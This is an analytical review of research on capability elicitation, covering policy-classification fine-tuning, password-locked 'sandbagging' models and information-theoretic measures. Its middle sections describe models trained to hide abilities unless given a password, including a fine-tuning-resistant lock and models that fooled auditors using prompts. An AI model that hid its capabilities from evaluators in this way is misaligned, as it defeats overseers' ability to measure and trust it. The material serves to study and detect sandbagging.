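For translation, a model mainly needs general knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash with five examples translated English into Efik, a Nigerian language, better than an open model trained on about 1,000 sentence pairs, even when the open model had 250 further examples in its prompt. On policy change, the order was reversed, and GPT-5 even scored below the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Similarly, in Çelebi and Penczynski's voting game, large models did no better than small ones until the prompt included the codebook. If models mainly lacked general ability, the strongest ones should have had a clearer lead.

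### Most of GPT-5's errors concern the domain

Chang and colleagues separated errors about whether two directives share a policy domain from errors about the direction of change. The table gives each type as a share of all 1,000 pairs:

| Model | All errors | Wrong about the domain | Right about the domain, wrong about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 58.3% | 32.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, zero-shot | 61.2% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
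| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 37.4% | 22.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong domain judgements account for 56% of GPT-5's errors and 60% of the fine-tuned model's, but only 41% of the untrained Qwen3-14B's. They also account for much of the shortfall of the best prompted model, Qwen3-32B. When the researchers replaced its domain judgements with the annotators', its kappa rose from 0.337 to 0.576. That is higher than the fine-tuned model's score, although the replacement also supplied the answers for all 271 irrelevant pairs.

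The prompted models made opposite mistakes. GPT-5 recognised only 70% of the related pairs, while the Qwen models accepted 98% of them and most of the unrelated ones too. Chang and colleagues attribute this to differences between model families, but the prompts seem to have differed as well. GPT-5's figures come from the one-question prompt. The two-question prompt included instructions to be "liberal" and not to treat different jurisdictions as a reason to call directives unrelated. An early version of the two-question prompt also gave the share of related pairs as about 90%, when it was 73%. With that version, GPT-5 called more than 95% of the pairs related.

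With the two-question prompt, which also listed each directive's topic category, GPT-5's overall kappa was 0.279, the same as with five examples. It rose to 0.307 after the researchers corrected the 90% figure. But GPT-5 agreed with the annotators about the domain less than it had with the one-question prompt, with a kappa of 0.170 instead of 0.262. One wording made GPT-5 stricter than the annotators and the other made it more permissive, and neither prompt included the threshold the annotators had used.

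### The codebook changed after the labelling

The annotators labelled the pairs under an early instruction to choose "unrelated" only for clearly different subjects. The final codebook is stricter and requires related pairs to share a programme, regime or initiative. Two experts used it to relabel 119 pairs without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other about the domain 88% of the time, but with the original labels only about 43% to 45% of the time.

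The human ceiling of 0.527 is these two experts' agreement under the strict rule on 119 pairs, while the fine-tuned model's 0.524 is its agreement with the older labels on all 1,000. Because the scores measure different things, their closeness doesn't show that the model judges policy as well as an expert. A version trained to answer both questions reached 0.548, and it would be odd to conclude that it understands policy better than the experts.

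A further relabelling under the strict rule allows a more direct test:

| | Kappa with the original labels (1,000 pairs) | Kappa with the strict labels (117 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.337 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 0.524 | 0.113 |
| The original labels themselves | – | 0.082 |

Under the strict rule, GPT-5 agreed with the expert more than twice as well as the fine-tuned model, although GPT-5's prompt never mentioned that rule. The fine-tuned model had learned to reproduce labels that an expert using the final codebook would mostly reject. This is strong evidence that training taught the model a labelling convention, but the size of the reversal is uncertain because a single coder supplied the strict labels and the sample contained many borderline cases.

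The researchers also corrected the labels of 60 pairs to "irrelevant" because the later directive came from a place with no authority over the earlier policy, such as another prefecture. They then trained Qwen3-14B again on the corrected set. Measured against the corrected labels, its F1 for irrelevant pairs was 0.675, compared with 0.581 for the model trained on the original labels. The directives were the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the new labels. A prompt could also have included this rule about jurisdiction, but the two-question prompt included nearly the opposite rule.

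Examples in a prompt might have conveyed such conventions too. When Mishra and colleagues switched the category definitions, Mistral 7B's weighted F1 on the switched categories was below 0.03 with examples that kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 with examples that had the new ones. This shows that a model can learn a convention from its prompt without any change to its weights. But the examples were the most similar ones from a collection of thousands, so the result doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

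Stating a convention in the prompt can also make training more effective. Bornschein and colleagues swapped "yes" and "no" in the answers to a navigation puzzle, and fine-tuned models did significantly better when the prompt included a note that the answers were flipped. Without that note, the models had to learn both the swap and the task from the labels.

### Training also improved judgements about direction

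Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B reduced errors about the direction of change by 21.5 percentage points but errors about the domain by only 2.3, so a convention about domains can't explain most of what training changed. Among related pairs that the model recognised as related, its accuracy on the direction rose from 49% to 76%.

Part of this improvement came from correcting a bias towards the label "consistency". Judging from the published precision and recall, the untrained model gave that label to about 690 of the 1,000 pairs, while the original annotators had given it to only 255. The fine-tuned model gave it to about 235. But the fine-tuned model also got better at telling the kinds of change apart, at least as the annotators had labelled them. Precision and recall both rose for expansion, restriction and reversal, whereas choosing those labels more often would alone normally lower their precision.

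That improvement is the best evidence in the study that the untrained model lacked something more than a rule about domains. But the improvement could still come partly from learning conventions, because the labels for direction also have unusual meanings. With the five-shot prompt, which included one pair of titles labelled "restriction", F1 on that label rose from 0.357 to 0.420 for GPT-5, from 0.217 to 0.331 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.195 to 0.317 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single pair of titles can't teach a model to compare regulations, but it might show that "restriction" can mean an exemption. It might also have just made the models choose the label more often.

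The experts' disagreements raise a similar doubt. When both experts thought a pair showed consistency, expansion or restriction, they chose the same category in only 7 of 20 cases, about as often as if they had guessed among the three. The fine-tuned model matched the original labels on about 62% of the pairs in those categories, even with its domain mistakes counted as errors. Twenty cases are very few, but a model that matches one set of labels more often than experts match each other has probably learned some of the annotators' habits.

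Reversals are less open to this objection, because experts coded them more reliably and they usually contain explicit words of repeal. Fine-tuning raised the share of reversals that Qwen3-14B found from 25% to 74%. But the researchers collected many of the reversal pairs by searching for words of repeal together with a reference to an earlier document, so a model could learn to look for the same signs. GPT-5 did fairly well on reversals without training. Its F1 was 0.618, and five examples raised it to 0.706. The fine-tuned model reached 0.780.

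A much weaker model, a 2023 version of Mistral 7B, gained almost as much from the labels. The same training raised its kappa from 0.182 to 0.492, higher than that of any prompted model. This suggests that much of what the task required could be learned from the labels. Training a small text classifier on the same pairs would show how much a model with little prior knowledge can learn from them, but Chang and colleagues report no such test. Their only simple baselines were always answering "irrelevant" and a measure of the two documents' similarity, which reached a kappa of only 0.092.

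Chang and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Short definitions and five titles didn't get the tested models to reproduce the original labels, and using 804 labelled pairs brought them much closer. The results don't show whether a prompt with the codebook and 50 full pairs would have worked, or how well newer models would do. GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model when the study appeared in November 2026. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), published that July, had already used GPT-5.5 to write altered versions of environmental laws for a test of legal reasoning. A stronger model might compare two directives better, but it would still have to guess which of the annotators' two rules the labels followed.

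## Models trained to hide a capability

Nobody knows whether Qwen3-14B could already compare policy directives before Chang and colleagues trained it, and the other applied cases have the same problem. When training raises a score, there is no known answer to check whether it added the capability or elicited an existing one. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models that certainly had a capability but didn't show it, and counted how many training examples it took to bring the capability out.

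### A password that unlocks good answers

For mathematics, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They trained it to give good solutions when a password appeared before and after the problem, and otherwise to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the poor solutions in the training data came after a decoy password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that only the real password would work.

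The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do. The researchers then fine-tuned it on good solutions to new problems, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back on a separate set of test problems. They used four tasks, all with models of about the same size:

| Task | What the model writes | Training examples needed to recover most of the hidden performance |
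|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | A program | Often one |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | A worked solution | Often one |
| Code critiques | An explanation of what is wrong with a program | Scores levelled off after a few examples, well short of the password score |
| MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | One letter | A few hundred |

On the first three tasks, 512 examples worked little better than four. With only one example, the model went through it 256 to 1,024 times. The researchers chose the number of passes using the test scores, so their results are probably slightly better than someone without the test answers would get.

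### Why one letter does less than a worked solution

MMLU questions have four options, so a correct letter carries at most two bits of information. In Krasheninnikov's talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024), one of the researchers described the letter as "just one token of information". A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens. If it had 300 tokens averaging one bit each, it would contain as much information as at least 150 letters. That is at least the right order of magnitude to explain the results.

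A letter is also easy to memorise. After enough passes over one question, a model can learn to answer "C" to it without changing how it answers any other. Memorising a whole solution is harder, so training is more likely to push the model back towards the way of working that produces such solutions. And letters often fail to distinguish good answers from poor ones, because a model that guesses is still right a quarter of the time.

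Some of the difference in sample counts between tasks may come from differences in setup. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower, so each pass changed the model less, and they locked Mistral 7B instead of a DeepSeek model.

A later experiment supports the explanation, though. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (sandbagging means concealing one's true capabilities in a test), Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B, which they called Cedar, to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B unless it received a password. One of their tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that the models reason about in writing before they choose an answer. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single transcript of a Claude model solving one of these questions raised its score above what it reached with the password. So multiple choice doesn't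 always require hundreds of examples, at least when the example includes the reasoning. Cedar was also ten times the size of Mistral 7B, which may have helped.

### Training on one subject unlocks others

A few hundred MMLU answers are very unlikely to have taught Mistral 7B the subjects, because each question tests a separate fact. The best evidence for this comes from training on one subject and testing on another. Greenblatt and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into four groups: science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They fine-tuned the locked model on 512 questions from one group and tested it on the others. Scores usually rose about as much as after training on a mixture of all four groups, although this varied by subject. On MATH, training on algebra unlocked geometry almost perfectly. In a model trained to hide both programming and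 mathematics, training on problems from either one also unlocked the other.

Giving each subject its own password did not stop training on one subject from unlocking the others. Answers to biology questions don't teach a model contract law, so the gain in law must come from something the model could already do.

Transfer between biology and contract law is much better evidence of elicitation than the number of examples, since the two share almost nothing except the format. The transfer between court databases and between hospital tasks was weaker evidence because those tasks may have required the same rules or skills. A clean test for expert classification would train a model on one codebook and test it on another with unrelated categories.

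If training a model on one task doesn't improve its score on another, that is weak evidence that it lacks the capability for the second task. Taylor and colleagues trained a second locked model, Oak, to hide only its ability to solve computer security puzzles. Fine-tuning Oak on a reasoning or programming problem did not improve its puzzle score, but fine-tuning it on one solved puzzle raised that score by about 36 points. Cedar, which hid its abilities much more broadly, improved on most tasks after training on a single example from a different task.

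Training on one task can also improve an ordinary model's performance on others. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been trained to hide a capability, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one programming transcript, as much as it gained from an example of those tasks. Such transfer can therefore be evidence that a model had more ability than it showed, but not that anyone had trained it to hide that ability. Some of the 10 points may be luck, because the researchers chose the number of training passes that raised the score most.

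### Poor examples limit how much comes back

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers written by Llama 7B, which were often wrong. The models then did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password. Training on more of these answers didn't fix this, because a model trained to copy mistakes learns to make some of them, even if it could have given the right answer.

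Correct examples can have a similar effect, as they did in the code critique task. Fine-tuning the locked model on the reference critiques left a large performance gap, but fine-tuning it on critiques from the strong model it had learned to imitate when given the password recovered nearly all of the performance. The researchers suggest that the locked model had trouble reproducing the reference critiques.

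A trained expert classifier can fall short for the same reason, as Frydman-Gani and colleagues' model probably did after training on incomplete labels.

Someone who can recognise good answers but can't write good examples can still train a model on its own output. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked models generate many answers, then trained them on the correct ones, repeating this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques. It did much worse on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to train on.

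### What a need for hundreds of labels shows

A label on a pair of policy directives is much more like an MMLU answer letter than a worked solution. A label with five possible values carries at most 2.3 bits, and a yes-or-no label on a psychiatric note carries at most one. A model that already had the whole capability could therefore need hundreds of such labels to show it, so Qwen3-14B's steady improvement with more labelled pairs doesn't establish that it was learning to compare policies for the first time.

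It doesn't establish the opposite either, because a model can learn the annotators' rules from a few hundred expert labels. Every pair of directives falls under the same five categories, whereas knowing the answer to one MMLU question is almost no help with the next. LegalBERT, which probably had far less capability to elicit, did well on the Texas court sentences after training.

One example can teach a task if the task is simple enough. Taylor and colleagues tested their models at noughts and crosses against an opponent that always made the same moves. After training on one successful game, most models scored close to 100%, since they only had to repeat it. Success after training on a few examples is therefore evidence of elicitation only if those examples contain too little information to teach the task, which is why Donoway and colleagues measure information instead of counting labels.

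The results also suggest a smaller experiment for expert tasks, training on labels accompanied by the annotators' written reasons. If a dozen of these examples work as well as several hundred bare labels, it is less likely that training taught the model the skill, because it saw so few. But the reasons might also state a labelling convention, so the disputed cases would again need separate scores.

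### Does a locked model resemble an ordinary one?

An ordinary model that does badly on a policy question hasn't learned to imitate a weaker model, so it may need quite a different number of examples. Roger and Greenblatt accept this in a post about the experiments and say the difference could go either way. Ordinary models might be easier to elicit, because training them on good examples in a few areas already tends to improve their answers in many others. But they might also be harder to elicit, because they may never have practised giving excellent answers. The locked models had practised this whenever they saw the password, which probably made those answers easier to bring out.

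The experiments don't settle whether ordinary models are harder or easier to elicit on expert classification than models trained to hide a capability. If they are harder, they could need even more than a few hundred labels to show a capability they have, which strengthens the case against inferring that it is missing. If they are easier, a need for hundreds of labels would be somewhat better evidence that the capability was missing.

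Fine-tuning may also hide a capability only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to lists of numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the task first and then the lock, but all of them eventually unlocked. In some of the main experiments, further training on poor answers also raised scores slightly, which suggests that almost any training can loosen some of these locks. That effect was much too small to explain the main results.

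Some password locks resist fine-tuning far better than others. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fine-tuned eleven models with ordinary password locks and recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. They then added a mechanism to one model that scrambled its internal activity whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of that model's hidden performance, although it still scored within four points of its original level when given the password. A model may therefore have a capability even when training on good examples fails to recover it.

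Greenblatt and colleagues' models are also small and old by now, but the main result has held up in larger ones. Le and colleagues' models had up to 32 billion weights, and Cedar and Oak had 70 billion. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still described fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method and said it needs few correct examples. Roger and Greenblatt note that smarter models generally learn from fewer examples, so a leading model of late 2026 may need fewer than a few hundred letters.

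### When examples in the prompt fail

These sample counts all come from fine-tuning, so they don't show how many examples a few-shot prompt would need. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing whether prompts can recover a hidden capability, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist prompting. The exception is MMLU, where every prompt contained one correctly answered question and the model had still learned to answer badly.

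Taylor and colleagues tested prompts, including few-shot ones, on models built to withstand them. One group of researchers trained five models, and a second group tried to find out which were hiding abilities without knowing how they had been trained. Cedar, which was hiding an ability, gained less from the prompts than two models that were hiding nothing. Before the investigators could use fine-tuning, they named Cedar as the only model they would trust. Irrelevant prompts sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing by as much as prompts meant to reveal hidden abilities did.

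Examples in the prompt helped Cedar little and fine-tuning raised its score a great deal, but Cedar already had the capability before fine-tuning. It is therefore a clear counterexample to the inference that a model with such results lacks the capability. Its makers designed it to behave this way, so it isn't evidence of how often the inference is wrong for ordinary models.

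## Measuring how much the training had to supply

In the password experiments, one worked solution often did as much as hundreds of single-letter answers, so counting examples is a poor way to measure how much the training supplied. Donoway and colleagues instead use excess description length, which estimates how many bits of information a model takes from its training labels that also help it with new items. The fewer bits a model needs to reach a good score, the more likely it is that the training elicited something it already had rather than taught it something new.

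### Loss as the length of a message

Training produces a loss for each label, which is high when the model gave the correct label a low probability. In bits, the loss is −log₂ p, where p is that probability. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 0.87 gives 0.2 bits.

The loss is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice has a set of news reports with protest labels, and Bob has the same reports without the labels. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction, with shorter messages for labels the model gives higher probability. They both then train their copies on that label, and Alice sends the next one in a code based on the updated model. The losses add up to the total length of her messages. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she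 never sent him any weights.

Part of what Alice sent is no help with future reports, because even the trained model is unsure about some labels. Donoway and colleagues subtract that part:

excess description length = (sum of the losses on each label, before the model trains on it) − (number of labels × final loss on new items)

The sum covers only the first pass through the data, because Alice sends each label once, even if the model trains on it again later. The final loss is measured on items outside the training set, so memorising the training labels does not in itself lower it. On a graph of the loss during training, the result is the area between the curve and its final level, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) shows for a closely related quantity.

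### Two models with the same scores

Two hypothetical models each learn a yes-or-no category from 100 labels. Both start with a loss of 1 bit per label, the same as guessing, and end at 0.2 bits.

The quick model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first four labels and 0.2 bits on each of the other 96. The total is 4 × 1 + 96 × 0.2 = 23.2 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves 3.2 bits.

The steady model's loss falls by 0.008 bits with every label. Its losses add up to 60.4 bits, and subtracting the same 20 leaves 40.4.

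A table of scores before and after training would show no difference between them. But the quick model needed only a few labels to find out what to do, while the steady model was still learning from the last ones. The contrast also appears if training stops earlier on the same curves:

| Labels used | Quick model, total bits | Quick model, bits per label | Steady model, total bits | Steady model, bits per label |
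|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.06 | 10.2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 40.4 | 0.40 |

A second sign, according to Donoway and colleagues, is how the number of bits absorbed per label changes as the training set grows. This number falls with elicitation, because the extra labels are redundant, but it can rise for a while with teaching, because each new label adds to a skill that is still incomplete.

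A low total suggests elicitation only if the final score shows that performance improved, because a model that learns nothing also absorbs about 0 bits.

### What the measure counts

The simplest check is to train on random labels. If a coin toss decides each label, the model's loss is 1 bit per label during training and still 1 bit per label on new items afterwards, so the excess is zero however long it trains. Donoway and colleagues report that the measure fell to nearly zero in real models when they shuffled the training labels. An expert task with rare categories might leave a small excess, because a model that initially predicts protests in half the reports can still learn from shuffled labels that they are uncommon.

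A single label can settle which rule applies. Suppose a model thinks eight definitions of "protest" are equally likely, and only one of them excludes strikes. A strike labelled "no" leaves only that definition. The model had given "no" a probability of 1/8, so the label costs 3 bits, and the model now knows how to treat every later strike. (The paper caps one label's contribution at the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is 1 bit for "yes" and "no". That is correct as an average for a model with accurate expectations, but a surprising label can exceed it.)

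Donoway and colleagues use a case like this to explain why a few examples can be enough for elicitation. The model can already apply every candidate rule and only has to identify which one the user wants. The same reasoning applies to labelling conventions. A model that learns ACLED's rule from one strike needs very few bits, whether or not the rule was in its earlier training data. Good performance after a few bits is therefore evidence that no large skill was missing, but it doesn't show that the model already had the annotators' category.

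Tasks made of many separate concepts behave quite differently. Suppose a task has K equally common concepts, the model has to see one example of each, and learning a concept saves Δ bits on every later item that uses it. After n labels, the expected total is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a saving of 1 bit each, this gives:

| Labels | Total bits | Bits per label |
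|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

The model predicts the first ten labels poorly, but what it learns from them helps with at most a tenth of new items. The benefit per label peaks at about 1.8 labels per concept, then declines as more labels repeat concepts already covered.

The psychiatric notes, with their 109 concepts, are a natural place to look for this pattern. Finding it there wouldn't prove that training had taught the models psychiatry, because learning 109 small habits of wording from one hospital would produce the same curve as learning 109 pieces of medical knowledge.

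The number of bits absorbed also depends on how often a rule applies. If strikes make up 5% of reports and the right rule saves 1 bit on each of those, learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.05 bits per report. The same rule could raise macro-F1 a great deal, so a large gain in macro-F1 can come from absorbing very few bits.

Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve. Suppose a model puts only 1% of its probability on the two allowed answers, split evenly, and the rest on other ways of starting a reply. The first label then takes 7.6 bits to encode, of which 6.6 have nothing to do with protests. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand with clear instructions or a few examples. Otherwise, a survey coder's model that has to learn to return a category for "xxx" would seem to be learning about survey answers.

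### How little some models need

Researchers can also limit the information directly, by letting training change only a few of the model's weights. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model. The relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap recovered followed an S-shaped curve across several task types and model families.

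At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, far too few for a large body of knowledge. This makes elicitation the likely explanation for tasks with long answers, such as worked solutions. The argument is less convincing for classification, because the 804 labels on policy directives carry at most about 1,870 bits. In principle, 100 weights could store all of them, though in practice weights hold much less than their full capacity.

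In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, while adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Knowledge of arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model had the knowledge and only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers.

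The size of that gain is doubtful, however. The same paper also reports a baseline from another group that puts the untrained model at 88.2%. Measured from there, training the 13 numbers would have added less than four points. Both baselines are for the same model on the same benchmark, so much of the apparent gain could come from how the researchers asked the questions before training.

These experiments show how little elicitation can require, but they don't show that teaching requires more. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the two using excess description length. It found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that in many cases a few bits in a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance.

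Researchers can test whether prior knowledge causes the difference by controlling what a model knows in advance. Donoway and colleagues describe experiments in which they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then measured the target task. The earlier training cut the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and reversed the trend in bits per label, so a task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation. This is much more convincing than comparing one task the model is assumed to know with another it is assumed not to know, because the researchers changed the model's knowledge and kept the task the same.

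A model's size also affects how much it gains from a few examples. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. The same 29 examples can hardly have taught only the largest model to reason from scratch, so it probably had more capability to elicit.

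The smaller models' loss on held-out examples improved, though their performance barely changed. Excess description length depends only on losses, so by that measure they could appear to have learned something useful. They may have become better at predicting the style of DeepSeek's reasoning without getting better at reasoning.

### Counting the bits in a prompt

The same calculation works, at least mathematically, when the weights stay fixed. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's total loss over a sequence of examples is exactly this kind of message length. Each label adds less to the total the better the model predicts it from the examples before it. A researcher could therefore put 50 labelled policy pairs in a prompt, record the probability the model gives each label before reading it, add up the corresponding losses, and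 subtract 50 times the average loss on new pairs.

The result would need to be interpreted cautiously. Elmoznino and colleagues trained their models on artificial problems, such as fitting lines through points and working out a code from the game Mastermind. They found that current methods can fail to generalise to new tasks. The measurement also requires the probability of each label, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

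Counting the possible labellings gives a limit even without these probabilities. Five texts can be labelled with five categories in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways, so the labels carry at most log₂ 3,125 ≈ 11.6 bits. If the reader knows that each category appears exactly once, as in the few-shot prompt for policy change, only 120 arrangements remain and the limit falls to 6.9 bits. That is enough to choose among about a hundred ready-made interpretations of the task, but far too little to convey how annotators decided hundreds of borderline cases one by one.

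The limit applies only to the labels, but the example texts also carry information. Five titles show what kind of documents the model will see and how officials phrase them, and five full pairs of directives would probably take thousands of bits to transmit. Most of that information is irrelevant to the categories, but some of it may help, as Min and colleagues' test with unrelated sentences showed. So a large gain from a prompt with 11.6 bits of labels may draw on more than 11.6 bits of information.

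*How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared classifiers fine-tuned with and without a written task prompt. The prompt was often worth hundreds of labelled items on average, even though both groups of models were trained on labels.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts and training on a common scale by counting everything the user supplies. They look for the shortest computer program that gets a given model to a given score. The program may contain a prompt, a training set or new weights, all in compressed form, so the example texts count along with the labels. (The hypothesis in the title is that models learn almost all their knowledge before fine-tuning, which mostly brings it to the surface.)

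The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K by themselves. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2%. Few-shot prompts generally worked best at the shortest program lengths, training on a subset of the data at medium lengths, and added weights at the longest.

They also ran the methods on models with random weights, the same kind of control as training a small network on the images in a prompt. The randomly initialised OLMo3-7B got at most 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%, so the supplied data couldn't have taught the task from scratch. The gap was smaller for instruction following, where the random model got 26.6% and the pretrained one 68.5%.

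The measured length is only an upper limit, because nobody can prove that a program is the shortest one that reaches a given score. A researcher who needed a megabyte may have overlooked a 500-byte prompt that reaches the same score.

### The training method changes the answer

Excess description length also depends on how well someone trains the model. Suppose the quick model from the earlier example is trained poorly, so its loss drops after 40 labels instead of four. Its losses then add up to 40 × 1 + 60 × 0.2 = 52 bits, and the excess is 32 bits instead of 3.2. The model now looks almost like the steady learner, even though its original knowledge is the same.

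Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information. They recommend using the same method when comparing models or tasks. That makes comparisons fairer, but a method may work well for one model and badly for another, and the resulting gap would look like a difference in knowledge.

The 13-number experiment shows that the training method can matter. Morris and colleagues got 91% accuracy with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from whether each is right. When they trained the same 13 numbers to reproduce written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning scored 95% and training on written solutions scored 84%. They explain that a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and a model trained to copy it has to use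 its limited capacity on them. Someone who had tried only training on written solutions would have concluded that the task needed a far larger change to the model.

Results also varied by model family: in a test of two smaller models with 100 numbers trained, Qwen averaged 74% on the same problems and Llama 60%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training. If so, the training may have partly elicited memory of particular problems rather than skill at mathematics, and we can't tell the two apart from how little information the training had to supply. All their results come from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. With expert labels, a model's answer can at best be checked against the annotators' own decision.

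### No agreed line

Even with a fixed method, someone has to decide how many bits separate elicitation from teaching, because the formula gives no reason to put the threshold between 3.2 and 40.4 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose a single program length and score at which an adaptation counts as "superficial", so they report the whole trade-off between length and score.

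Donoway and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on how many weights the training may change. Fine-tuning only a small set of weights starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the model absorbs too many bits per trained weight. They found this threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. These are observations without a theoretical explanation.

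The rule is also hard to apply to small sets of expert labels. LoRA, which Chang and colleagues used, trains at least about 3 million weights in a model of 8 billion. Even if the model absorbed all 1,870 bits in the 804 labels, it would store about 0.0006 bits per trained weight, well below both thresholds. To see any difference, a researcher would have to repeat the training with smaller sets of weights, perhaps 1,000 to 100,000.

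Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one by what the model can reach, rather than by how much it learns. Training elicits a capability if it makes the model more likely to do something it could already do in a realistic number of attempts, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. The distinction therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. A correct proof that appears once in 100 attempts is within reach if 100 attempts are allowed, but not if only one is. In intermediate cases, the model could produce the behaviour only through a series of unlikely steps. Li and Liu say there is no single correct way to measure their concept.

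Their account explains why a sudden jump in performance needn't mean a new ability. If training rewards a rare but good answer, that answer steadily becomes more likely relative to other answers, but a user who sees only the model's most likely answer won't notice any change until the good answer ranks first.

The number of attempts a model needs to produce the correct expert label is nearly useless as a test, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question at random will get the label within a few attempts. A useful test would have to require the model to produce something harder to guess, such as the annotators' reasons or consistent decisions across many items.

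### Expert tasks mix what is known and unknown

A single total can hide that a model already knew part of a task. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match the names of symptoms and other bodily traits with their official codes in a medical vocabulary. Terms that the model already associated more strongly with their codes became learnable sooner, and reached a higher peak rate of learning, than terms with a moderate association. The researchers tentatively suggest that training only had to shift probability towards codes the model already treated as plausible. One training run can therefore elicit some facts and teach others. But this task was to recall facts, and judging a new case might not divide as neatly into what was elicited and what was taught.

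In expert classification, labelling conventions add to the number of bits that training must supply. Suppose the correct label for the steel mill's exemption from higher electricity prices is "restriction", and a model gives that label a probability of only 1%. Its loss on the label is 6.6 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for a model that guesses evenly among five categories. A model that accurately applies the ordinary meaning of the word may therefore need more bits from training than one that guesses. Correcting badly set probabilities, as training did for gpt-oss-120b on hospital events, also adds to the total.

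The existing tests don't show how much these effects matter. *Bits That Count* covered arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning, but not expert classification with a codebook. The policy learning curve doesn't help here, because it shows agreement with the annotators rather than the losses the formula needs.

Researchers who fine-tune a model on expert labels could save those losses with almost no extra effort, and could run the training twice, once with the full codebook in every prompt and once without it. If the model absorbs 600 bits without the codebook and 50 with it, and both runs reach the same final loss, then most of what the labels supplied was already in the written rules, or the rules were at least enough to bring it out. If the model still absorbs nearly 600 bits with the codebook, the labels supplied something the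 rules didn't, either a skill or the annotators' unwritten habits. Testing the trained model on an unrelated codebook would help show which.

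## An audit of published evaluations

Measurements like these need access to the model and its training, and readers of a published score usually have neither. A weak baseline may reflect an old model or a minimal set-up. For example, GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model when its results on policy texts appeared.

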